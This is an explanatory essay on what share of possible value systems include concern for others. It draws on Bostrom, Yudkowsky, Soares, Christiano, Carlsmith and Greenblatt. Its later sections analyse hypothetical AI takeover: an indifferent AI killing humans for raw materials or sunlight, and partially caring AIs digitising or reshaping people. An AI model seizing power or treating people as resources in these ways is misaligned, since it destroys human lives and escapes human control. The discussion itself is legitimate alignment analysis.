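# Whether values drawn from the space of all possible values would usually include concern for other beings

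## What the question asks

An agent is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve its goals. Humans are agents, but philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers also argue about aliens, future machines and hypothetical minds. Such an agent could want friendship, warmth or as many paperclips as possible. The question is what share of an agent's possible goals include some concern for other beings, and in particular a wish not to harm humans.

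The question arises whenever someone has to guess how a powerful agent will behave without knowing what it wants. Not knowing the agent's values is fairly safe if most possible values include some care for others, and dangerous if hardly any do. People who disagree about the answer often mean different things by "concern", and it is harder than it seems to define what share of possible values include it.

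### Values written as numbers

A value system consists of the things an agent wants for their own sake and how strongly it wants each one relative to the others. Decision theorists represent it as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An outcome is a complete way the world could turn out, as far as the agent's choices can affect it. The philosophers Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, and Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, both represent values this way when studying what agents with unknown goals would do.

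Three simplified outcomes are enough to show the idea. Suppose a miner controls a valley with copper under it and a village in the middle. She can dig up everything, which yields 100 tonnes and kills the villagers. She can dig around the village, which yields 90 tonnes and leaves the villagers as they were. Or she can leave the copper alone and clean up the river, which yields no copper and improves the villagers' lives. If copper is all she wants, her utilities for these outcomes might be 1, 0.9 and 0.

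The scale is arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are not, because they determine how she chooses under risk. The standard assumption is that an agent maximises expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. This miner would take a guaranteed 90 tonnes over an 80 percent chance of 100 tonnes and a 20 percent chance of none, because the first option has an expected utility of 0.9 and the second 0.8.

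Nothing in her three numbers refers to the villagers. They die in the outcome she likes best, and she has nothing against them.

### Concern, and cooperation that merely pays

Intrinsic concern is caring how another being fares for its own sake. It is close to what philosophers mean by altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes the standard account, in which altruism is an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, meaning a desire for it that is not a means to something else.

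Behaviour alone is a poor guide to which kind of want is present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes a driver who slows down where children are playing, both because she does not want to hurt them and because she does not want a penalty for reckless driving. Her caution counts as altruistic as long as care for the children is one of her motives, even though she is only trying not to make them worse off. A bystander can't tell how much each motive contributes, though the difference may show if there are no police.

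Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a starker example of a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It might treat people well as long as doing so got more decimals calculated. Once it expected to calculate more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". Such cooperation may keep people safe for a long time, but it depends on circumstances, and the agent does not value it for its own sake.

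Some awkward cases fall in between. In one, also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student of literature thinks Joyce's *Ulysses* is a supreme achievement and wants it to have readers who love it, but doesn't care how those readers fare. He wants this for its own sake, it requires people, and they might well benefit from it, but it still isn't concern for them. So a value system can refer to people, and even require them to be alive, without including concern for them, and any estimate of the share has to exclude such cases.

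### Four readings of "includes concern for others"

Suppose the miner cares a little about the villagers and adds a tenth of their welfare score to her utility from copper. That score is 0 if they die, 0.8 if they live as before and 1 if they live better. A malicious miner would instead subtract a tenth of the score.

| Outcome | Copper | Indifferent miner | Mildly kind miner | Malicious miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
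| Dig up everything; villagers die | 100 tonnes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dig around the village; villagers live as before | 90 tonnes | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Leave the copper; villagers live better | 0 tonnes | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Does the mildly kind miner's value system include concern for others? There are at least four things one could mean.

On the *preference reading*, she is concerned for others if she prefers, other things equal, that they are unharmed. She does, since between two outcomes with the same amount of copper, she picks the one in which the villagers are alive.

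The *weight reading* requires that others' welfare has some positive weight, so that she would give something up for it. She meets this requirement too, because keeping the villagers alive is worth 0.08 to her, as much as 8 tonnes of copper. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth placed an indefinite number of such mixed characters between pure egoism and pure benevolence. For them, the happiness of others "counts for a fraction".

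On the *refusal reading*, an agent has concern for others only if she will not harm them, however much she would gain. The miner lacks concern in this sense. The ore under the village is 10 tonnes, more than 8, so she digs and the villagers die.

The remaining reading is the *best-outcome reading*, on which the outcome she ranks highest must be one in which others fare well. She fails again, because digging around the village scores 0.98 and her top outcome scores 1.00. But with the same values, she would pass if 5 tonnes lay under the village instead of 10, because digging around it would then score 0.95 plus 0.08, or 1.03, and rank highest.

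So one agent has concern on two readings and lacks it on the other two, and the readings come apart in other ways when her values change a little. Suppose she looked at the villagers only to break exact ties in copper. She would satisfy the preference reading and fail the weight reading, since she would never give up a gram for them, and as exact ties hardly ever happen the villagers would get almost nothing out of it. (Strictly, no utility function can represent her if copper comes in every possible quantity. Each quantity would need its own gap on the number line, and the line does not have room for so many.)

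An agent can also refuse to do certain things to others without giving any weight to their welfare. A miner might never dig under an inhabited house, whatever lay beneath it, and yet let a flood drown the village rather than give up a tonne of copper to stop it. The philosopher Robert Nozick called limits on what one may do to people "side-constraints", as distinct from goals to promote. Pomona College's *Nozick on Rights* illustrates the difference with a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. If no other consequences matter, a sheriff who only wants fewer deaths will carry out the execution, while one under a constraint against killing the innocent will refuse, even though ten people will die.

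The best-outcome reading is the easiest to satisfy by accident. If only the villagers knew how to work the mine, even the indifferent miner would most prefer an outcome in which they stayed healthy.

The strength of the concern matters as much as its presence. If the mildly kind miner's weight were cut from a tenth to a trillionth, she would still satisfy the preference and weight readings, but she would spare the villagers only if she had to give up almost nothing to do so. *Minimal concern* is intrinsic concern so weak that an agent would devote only a tiny share of its resources to it, such as a trillionth.

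The malicious miner is the opposite case, an agent that wants harm to others as an end in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* treats such an ultimate desire as neither egoistic nor altruistic. In the valley she makes the same choice as the indifferent miner, who merely has a use for the ground. If there were no copper, the indifferent miner would go home, but the malicious one would still give up as much as 8 tonnes from her own stock to see the villagers dead. A value system without concern may therefore be indifferent or hostile, and an estimate of how many lack concern does not establish how many are hostile.

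### What can exist and what is likely

Most discussions of the subject start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and "intelligence" is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone can accept the thesis and still think that wanting only paperclips is unreasonable or wicked.

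In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by imagining aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip humans make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could use the same planning, so such an agent can exist. By the same argument, if people could work out how to be nice to someone for a billion dollars, an agent that is nice without being paid can exist too.

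In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe would severely hamper any agent that had it. Armstrong excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

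The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents can exist. In Yudkowsky's formulation it has the form "there exists at least one possible agent such that", so a single such agent would make it true. It does not establish how many such agents are possible or how often any process would produce one. Similarly, any string of letters can appear on a printed page, but a page from a library is far more likely to hold sentences than gibberish. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal.

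Readers have still mistaken one claim for the other, despite careful wording. Armstrong also gives a weaker version, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's possible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this can mean two things. Armstrong probably meant that very few pairings of intelligence and goal are impossible. The more natural reading, according to the essay, is that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any set of goals, a much bigger claim that needs its own argument. Gallow assumes something like the bigger claim to see what follows, namely that without careful planning, an agent's desires are like a random draw from all possible desires. But Gallow also thinks it fair to doubt this, since an agent trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to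 want any of the countless alternatives.

### What a share of possible values could be

Counting can't establish what share of possible value systems include concern for other beings, because there are infinitely many value systems. Gallow proves that for any two acts whose expected consequences differ, infinitely many possible desires favour each act. If the acts are killing the villagers and sparing them, the count is infinite for both.

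Cosmologists have the same problem with theories in which space keeps producing new universes without end. Guth (2007), in *Eternal inflation and its implications*, explains it with whole numbers. If we count them in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on, the fraction that are odd approaches one half, which is the answer most people would expect. If we count them in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears exactly once, but the fraction approaches two thirds. The fraction is undefined until someone chooses a rule for sampling the infinite collection. Guth and Vanchurin (2011), in *Eternal Inflation, Global Time Cutoff Measures, and a Probability Paradox*, observe that without such a rule, a theory of endless universes can only separate possible events from impossible ones. In much the same way, the orthogonality thesis on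 its own allows for many value systems but doesn't determine what fraction of them include concern for other beings.

For values, the missing rule is a *distribution over values*, which assigns probabilities, adding up to one, to sets of possible value systems. It assigns them to sets because a single value system usually has probability zero, much as a dart has no real chance of hitting one exact point on a board. The share of value systems that include concern is then the probability that a value system drawn from the distribution includes it, on whichever of the four readings one has chosen.

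In the miner's valley, a utility function is just three numbers, one for each outcome. If a distribution treats the three outcomes alike and ties have probability zero, each outcome has a one in three chance of ranking highest. The best-outcome reading then gives a share of two thirds, counting the villagers as faring well whenever they live, because two of the three listed outcomes spare the village. If the distribution instead puts half the probability on the indifferent miner's values and spreads the other half as before, the share falls to one third, and each figure is correct for its own distribution.

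Some distributions are meant to express ignorance. Tarsney requires such a distribution to stay the same when the utilities of any outcomes are swapped (which makes it a *symmetric distribution*), to leave open every region of possible utility functions, and to give probability zero to indifference between all outcomes. Tarsney looks for results that hold under all of the many distributions that meet these conditions. Gallow assumes more, including that learning how much an agent likes some outcomes gives no information about how much it likes the others. Both approaches rest on something like the principle of indifference, the disputed rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nobody has reason to tell them apart.

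Other distributions describe a real population. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, assumed that each person puts some weight on another player's income, and that this weight varies between people from altruistic to spiteful. Levine then used the results of games played for money to estimate how the weights are distributed. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. More experiments could show that this estimate is wrong, but it is less clear what could show that a distribution meant to express ignorance is wrong.

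People have defended four views on this question. The first is that concern for others is very rare, because human minds are a small cluster among the possible ones. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that artificial agents would not automatically acquire a human sense of fairness or compassion. The second view is that strong concern may be rare but minimal concern is common, because an agent with many wants could easily have such a slight one among them. The third, held by some philosophers, is that reasoning itself leads to concern. Alan Gewirth, in Armstrong's summary, argued that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. The fourth is that the question has no definite answer, because no distribution over values has a better claim than its rivals to be the right one.

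## The case that concern for others is very rare

Bostrom thinks all human minds would form "a small and fairly tight cluster" in a space of every possible mind, arranged so that similar minds are close together. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities only because we are used to comparing people with other people. Their brains had the same layers and the same types of neuron, and someone who saw the brains side by side might be unable to tell which was whose.

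*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) starts from Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper describing the space of possible minds. It treats every mind as software and proves that there are infinitely many. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the space "mind design space" and suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. He draws humanity as a dot in this space, surrounded by a region of cleverer minds that we would still recognise as people, then a larger region of whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything else.

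Yudkowsky also gives a reason to distrust sweeping claims about minds. Among minds that can be specified with a trillion bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions, a claim about all minds has about 2 to the power of a trillion chances to be false. A claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. So it is rash to say either that every clever being would be kind or that no nonhuman being would be.

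People make such claims anyway because they imagine what they would do in the other mind's place. Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who noted that the covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist apparently assumed she was attractive in herself, without considering whether a giant insect would find her so. Bostrom thinks it would be a similar mistake to assume that a superintelligence must have the values we associate with wisdom, such as "benevolent concern for others".

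An artificial mind's motives could be less like ours than an alien's. Evolution would probably have given an alien some familiar motives, such as avoiding injury and protecting its offspring, and a social species might also have some loyalty to the group. An artificial mind need not have any of these. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom expects such a mind to be easier to build than one with human-like values.

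None of this establishes how common concern for others is. Ireland is a small part of the Earth's surface and gets a lot of rain, but it also rains in many other places. Many minds far from the human cluster might likewise care about others. To show that few do, one has to show that caring depends on details that other minds are unlikely to share. Yudkowsky attempts this with his argument from the complexity of value.

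### How much a concern for people has to specify

The complexity of value is the thesis that no short description picks out the outcomes humans would consider good. In technical terms, the thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that even the shortest computer program that produces them is long. *Complexity of value*, an article on the Alignment Forum, presents this as a further step after the orthogonality thesis, which allows for an agent that wants only paperclips. Even if such an agent is possible, good values might be hardly more complicated than a wish for diamonds, and then it might not be very hard to make a good agent.

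The article starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Items that serve as means to others still belong on the list, because a powerful enough agent might achieve the others without them. For instance, giving people a little more freedom often makes them a little happier, so an agent with little power that cared only about happiness might promote freedom. A very powerful agent with the same goal could instead make a vast number of brains and keep them all at maximum happiness without giving them any freedom.

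Concern for people is only one of the things humans value, but it too leaves a lot to specify, including who counts as a person. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares imagine an AI for which nearly all life forms count equally as people. It builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth.

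The agent's values also have to specify what is good for the beings it cares about. *Complexity of value* describes an imaginary exchange in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. As the person corrects it, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a human in a simulated world. The person objects that friendships ought to be with real people, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. At each stage, the AI needs a fact that it could not have worked out from the earlier answers.

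Concern for others also depends on how an agent makes trade-offs, both between people and between people and whatever else it wants. The mildly kind miner knew what was good for the villagers and still traded their lives for copper. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent that satisfies all of people's apparent preferences without ranking them. It grants their wishes for revenge as well as for love, and fills the world with pain.

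Finally, concern requires valuing others' welfare positively. The malicious miner has to know as much about the villagers' welfare as the kind one, since she subtracts the same score that the kind one adds. So every value system that includes concern has a hostile counterpart that is about equally complicated. Unless something favours kindness over malice, concern cannot be more common than hostility. On this view, most possible agents have neither, because their values don't refer to people at all.

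If concern for others depended on 20 independent yes-or-no choices, each with an even chance of going the right way, about one value system in a million would include it. *Complexity of value* uses 1,000 bytes as an illustrative length for a full definition of worthwhile happiness. That is 8,000 bits, and 8,000 coin tosses would all go the right way about once in 10 to the power of 2,408 attempts. But these figures hold only if the choices are independent and only one answer to each will do. An agent that counted every mammal as a person, for example, would draw the line in an odd place but still include humans.

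They also assume that the 1,000 bytes can't be made much shorter. The better evidence for this is that attempts to reduce all value to one principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt with pleasure, keep leaving out things that most people care about. The article argues more generally that there are far fewer short strings than long ones, so fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990. This is weaker evidence because it applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't picked at random. The motions of the planets also looked complicated before people found the short rules behind them.

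Yudkowsky argues that high intelligence would lead minds to the same physics but not to the same values, because reality "hits back" only at false beliefs. A mind that is wrong about falling rocks will make predictions that fail, and it can correct itself. But if a mind wants paperclips and gets them, the result gives it no reason to want something else.

Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent's values were drawn at random, with shorter specifications more probable, the outcome it most preferred among those it could bring about would almost certainly be worth next to nothing by human standards. This could be true even if the agent disliked no one. People take up space, matter and energy, and as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, flourishing people are hardly ever the most efficient way of getting something else. If the agent doesn't value people for their own sake, its favourite outcome will have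 something else in their place.

### Every human value except one

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* argues that values close to human ones may not lead to a world nearly as good as the one humans would choose. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. The mind works out which experience is best, then replays it until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach.

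Yudkowsky gives two more cases of the same kind. One mind wants all the feelings that humans enjoy but does not care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The other wants real discoveries but puts no value on experience, so its universe is full of discoveries that nobody is conscious to enjoy. In the Alignment Forum article's terms, an agent with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might produce none of the value rather than 95 percent of it. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured anything like them.

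Yudkowsky expects the vast majority of possible agents to lack the human taste for novelty as an end in itself. One objection is that boredom is useful, so any successful mind would have it. He answers that trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone who has just moved to a town benefits from trying different restaurants, because any of them might be the best and there are many evenings left to go back to it. Eventually further search is no longer worth the bad dinners, and an agent that wanted only good dinners would eat at the same place every night. Humans get tired of the place even when they know it is the best in town, because evolution made them value novelty for its own sake.

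Another reply is that wanting the future to be human is narrow-minded, since strange beings might find great value in goals we can't understand. Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy full of such beings, but thinks it will exist only if some agent wants it to. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and an agent could lack it, as the paperclip maximiser does.

*An even deeper atheism*, an essay by the philosopher Carlsmith, cites Katja Grace's observation that these examples are very particular ways of differing slightly from human values. Each removes a whole component of human value and leaves the rest perfect. A mind that cared about novelty a little less than we do, or had a slightly odd idea of friendship, might do much less damage.

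The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimize hard for the measure. Suppose that in ordinary years a mine's output and its neighbours' welfare rise together, because wages pay for doctors. Copper output then seems a good measure of welfare, but it may be highest in a year when the owner demolishes the neighbours' houses to mine the land beneath them. Similarly, a slightly wrong utility function may agree with the right one over familiar outcomes but disagree with it when a powerful agent searches through all the others. The outcome it ranks highest could then be no better, by the right standard, than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, since it still needs an explanation of when and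 why the agreement breaks down.

### A worthless best outcome is compatible with concern

The most famous example of fragile value is Yudkowsky's mind that lacks boredom but has almost every other human value, including compassion. He counts its future as worthless, even though the mind does not want strangers to suffer. It therefore has concern for others on the preference and weight readings, and nothing in the example suggests that it would harm anyone for gain.

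If value is fragile, very few value systems have a top-ranked outcome that humans would call good. But that outcome can be bad for reasons unrelated to how the system treats people, and caring about someone requires much less than getting everything right.

Excellent futures could be rare even if concern for others were common, as a recent independent argument for a narrow target illustrates. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so that a low score on any one makes the whole future much less valuable. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and one that does better than 999 in 1,000 others is worth about 0.48. Only about one future in 65 is worth even half of that. If one of the five factors were how much the people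 in charge care about others, nine futures in ten would score above 0.1 on it, so care would be common in this model.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, safe and wonderfully happy. On many moral views, it would fall far short of the best that humanity could achieve. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. An agent that aimed only for that society would miss nearly all the value, even though it cared deeply about the people in it.

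Humans may fail the test too. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever, or with living in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness, while negative utilitarians want to minimise suffering, which an empty universe would achieve. Each side might find the other's ideal future worthless, though both start from concern for others' welfare. Carlsmith does not think most humans are as bad as paperclip maximisers from one another's point of view, and takes the comparison as a reason to be careful with the argument.

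Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to part of this. They deny that a partial concern for people is a weak version of the whole. Suppose an agent wants humans not to feel pain and has no other wish concerning them. It could get what it wants by killing everyone painlessly. Giving this want more weight would not help, whereas the mildly kind miner would have spared the village if she had cared a little more. If most partial concerns are like this one, then counting all the value systems with some concern in them would greatly overstate how many are safe to live beside. (Whether a tiny amount of the right kind of concern might be common is a separate dispute.)

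The answer is strongest for agents that reshape the whole world to suit themselves. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a 2025 review of the book's argument, Carlsmith accepts that long-term goals which are not exactly right would lead to a nearly worthless world if an agent pursued them hard enough, unless they put real weight on something that *is* exactly right. But he denies that an AI needs exactly right goals to be safe. It could follow instructions and reject any chance to seize power, even if its motives were strange and its ideal world would be of no use to us. That is close to having concern on the refusal reading, and refusing to harm people doesn't require a complete account of what is good for them.

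### Pointing at what people want

An agent's values could refer to people and to whatever those people want, instead of listing everything they care about. A restaurant guest does the same by ordering "whatever she's having", which takes three words however complicated the dish is. The complicated part is then in the people, and the agent can learn it by studying them.

Yudkowsky himself proposed an indirect goal of this kind for a friendly AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A later summary of his 2008 essay *Mirrors and Paintings* describes the strategy as teaching a computer to look at human brains and deduce morality from them. The complexity thesis is compatible with such a goal. According to *Complexity of value*, there is no simple solution that is also "non-meta", meaning one that an agent could apply without looking at humans for more information. So a concern for humans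 can be short to describe even if human values are as complicated as Yudkowsky believes.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this in a footnote to the supplement. They write that instilling all of humanity's varied preferences in an AI can't be harder than giving it a goal that points at humanity and at "the stuff that those creatures are trying to do", which doesn't require anyone to list and weight each human desire. They think humanity could one day manage this in principle.

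They nonetheless call it a pipe dream for AIs made with current methods, which they consider too coarse to produce such a goal reliably. They add that the pointer involves many choices, since the agent needs the right notions of "humanity" and of what humans are trying to do. An agent that simply granted wishes would destroy everyone if one person wished for it. One that adopted people's values from the 2020s would hold their descendants to those values for tens of thousands of years.

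The difficulty of training an AI to have a goal has no direct bearing on how many possible value systems contain it, because a goal could be simple to state and very hard to instil. A goal that points to what people want still involves choices that affect the share of value systems that include concern for others. But there are far fewer of these choices than there are human desires, and some of the wrong ones still leave people alive and fairly content. "Make paperclips" is short only for a mind that already has the concept of a paperclip, and "help people get what they want" is about as short for a mind that already has the concepts of a person and a want.

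The article on complexity even allows that a very small program could find human values without using such concepts, by simulating the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and picking out one that resembled humanity. Such a program would be useless in practice, and monstrous to run because it would create and discard all the other species.

Other goals can have short descriptions too. A goal can refer to the wants of a single ant, or of someone who died long ago, as easily as to those of the people nearby. A rule that favoured short descriptions would make "help people get what they want" and "stop people from getting what they want" about equally probable, and both far more probable than a full list of human values.

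## The case that a little concern is common

Even if very few possible agents would build a future that humans would love, many might still leave humans alone. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for something like this in exchanges with Soares in 2023. Soares had argued that a broad concern for other beings is one of humanity's own values, and that other minds would not all arrive at it by being clever. Christiano objected instead to a further claim he saw in Soares's writing, that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all for raw materials.

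### Kindness as a share of resources

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend on helping existing weak agents get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense wants the real cows to get what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it. Someone who only liked the look of cows might be happiest with a field of purpose-built cow-shaped objects.

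Christiano's view is close to the weight reading, but he gives a number. He thinks humans collectively would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak creatures. Humans do kill cows, but only when they gain something that matters to them. He sets a far lower threshold for an AI, about a trillionth of its resources, which would be enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weak species but not for a real sacrifice. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90 percent confident that an AI would not give even that much.

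A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. In a comment on Soares's 2023 essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

### What it would cost to leave people alive

Soares's essay explains why an AI indifferent to humans would kill them. Living things contain energy it could use. If it surrounded the sun with collectors to catch all the light, the Earth would freeze. And people who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival.

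Christiano replies that these gains are tiny. He guesses that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to the AI's resources. Sparing people would mainly slow the AI down, because industry growing at full speed would wreck their habitat. Keeping the Earth livable might delay it by a month. Delay matters because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach, but this takes billions of years. If the AI's reach shrank steadily to nothing over 10 billion years, a month's delay would lose it one part in 120 billion of what it could have reached.

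An AI would also give up very little by leaving the Earth its sunlight, as Yudkowsky calculated in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). The Earth has a radius of about 6,400 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the sun, so its disc covers about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of a sphere around the sun at that distance. An AI that surrounded the sun with collectors would lose about that fraction of its energy if it left a gap to keep the Earth lit.

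Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares several ways of sparing people. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would take less. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take about a trillionth, though many people would regard that as death. Christiano accepts that the difference between these options matters if the AI would devote only a trillionth of its resources to people, but he doesn't think anyone has to die if it would devote a billionth.

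Yudkowsky makes a different point about how small a share of resources is needed. Bernard Arnault had $170 billion, and about half a billionth of that is $77, but Arnault won't send someone $77 just because he can afford to. He could spend $77 on a cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky later explained that he was answering people who think superintelligence is safe because the solar system is so large.

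Christiano can agree with this, since he doesn't claim that an AI with no wish to keep people alive would spend resources on doing so. He argues that keeping them alive would take so few resources that a very weak wish to do it would be enough. A very weak wish to be rid of them would also be enough to make the AI act on it.

### Many chances to be kind

Christiano expects such wishes because he thinks most minds are messy. A mind with many separate preferences has many chances to include a kind one. Suppose an agent has *n* preferences, each with an independent probability *p* of being kind. The chance that none is kind is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

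| Chance that one preference is kind | 1,000 preferences | 1 million preferences | 1 billion preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

When *p* is small, the chance that the agent has at least one kind preference depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. The agent almost certainly has one if the product is well above 1. If the product is well below 1, the chance is about equal to the product, so an agent with a thousand preferences has only about a one-in-a-million chance when *p* is one in a billion.

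Christiano adds that selection would hardly ever remove a preference that takes so few resources to satisfy. If one line of agents grew a trillionth more slowly in each generation than its rivals, it would be only a thousandth behind after a billion generations. Greenblatt makes an exception for races in which several AIs can't agree to slow down. An AI that spared people might then lose a large part of its resources, because its rivals would take whatever it left.

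An agent can also have at most a trillion preferences that each receive at least a trillionth of its resources. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Arnault, who would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

So even an extremely messy mind can make up for only a limited amount of complexity. Suppose again that a kind preference depends on independent fifty-fifty choices, and that an agent has a trillion preferences. If a kind preference takes 30 choices, the agent is practically certain to have one. If it takes 40, the chance is about 60 percent, and if it takes 50, the chance is less than one in 1,000. The agent would almost certainly not get the 8,000-bit definition of worthwhile happiness by chance, but it might well get a wish that refers to what people want.

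The argument is weaker still if the preferences are correlated. Suppose a million preferences are really variations on 100 themes, and the variations on each theme are either all kind or all unkind. If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of any kindness falls from near certainty to about 10 percent. With only one theme, it falls to 0.1 percent. Christiano includes this condition in his argument, saying that less correlated preferences provide more chances for kindness.

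Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect. Suppose we think it equally likely that *p* is one in 1,000 and that it is practically zero. An agent with a million preferences then has about a 50 percent chance of being a little kind, and giving it a billion would not raise that chance. Christiano is uncertain in roughly this way. He can see the probability that an advanced AI would care a bit about humans being as low as 50 percent, but not 10. He thinks *p* isn't tiny mainly because humans, the one intelligent species we know, have some kindness.

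Nobody knows how many separate preferences a mind has, or even how to count them, so we can't use the formula to settle whether a little concern is common. The formula also applies equally well to spite. If kind and spiteful preferences were equally likely, a messy enough agent would have both, and either could as easily be the stronger. Christiano sets spite aside in this argument. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have an active motive to kill people, and guesses that such motives add about 8 percentage points to the chance that a large share of people die after an AI takeover.

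### How a little kindness could go wrong

Soares concedes that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, there is a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. His doubts are about "precisely the right way". He argues that the property Christiano describes is underdefined, and he calls it *pseudokindness* because he thinks the word "kindness" has too many other associations.

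An agent could try to satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, following their usual choices, or working out what they would want if they were wiser. These can lead to very different lives. For example, it is unclear whether satisfying a baby's preferences means letting the baby grow up. A clever enough AI could work out which interpretation we would prefer, but it would need a reason to use that one. Soares thinks most ways of caring about weak agents would end with people dead, though he wasn't sure he would put the probability above 90 percent.

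Yudkowsky and Soares return to this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that AIs would pick up preferences from whatever concepts they came across, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk connected with peer pressure and our tribal past. But for the sake of argument, they imagine an AI with millions or billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". The AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to that preference.

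Yudkowsky and Soares describe other scenarios besides the nematode paradise and the careless granting of wishes, to show how many forms "caring a little" can take. They don't predict any of them. In one, an AI keeps humans apart so that they can't kill one another and gives each a limited supply of wishes, with which all but the most thoughtful ruin their minds or their lives. In another, an AI lets humanity grow and change, but steers the changes until people have become something that suits the AI. In a third, an AI decides that it can't spare much matter, so it digitises everyone's brains and leaves them in a simulated world, where the first people to master it rule as dictators until the stars die out.

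They also expect the AI's other preferences to distort its preference for kindness. Soares says he might pay $5 for all fish to get what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. He would rather have the second outcome, so he would spend nothing on the first, even though he can easily afford it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the supplement, that human conservation is like this too. People campaign for pandas while the giant earwig dies out with little notice. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. With the technology, people might well alter the flies to cause less pain or make them use plants instead. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise find some of our states of mind abhorrent, and breed humans without loneliness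 or without music.

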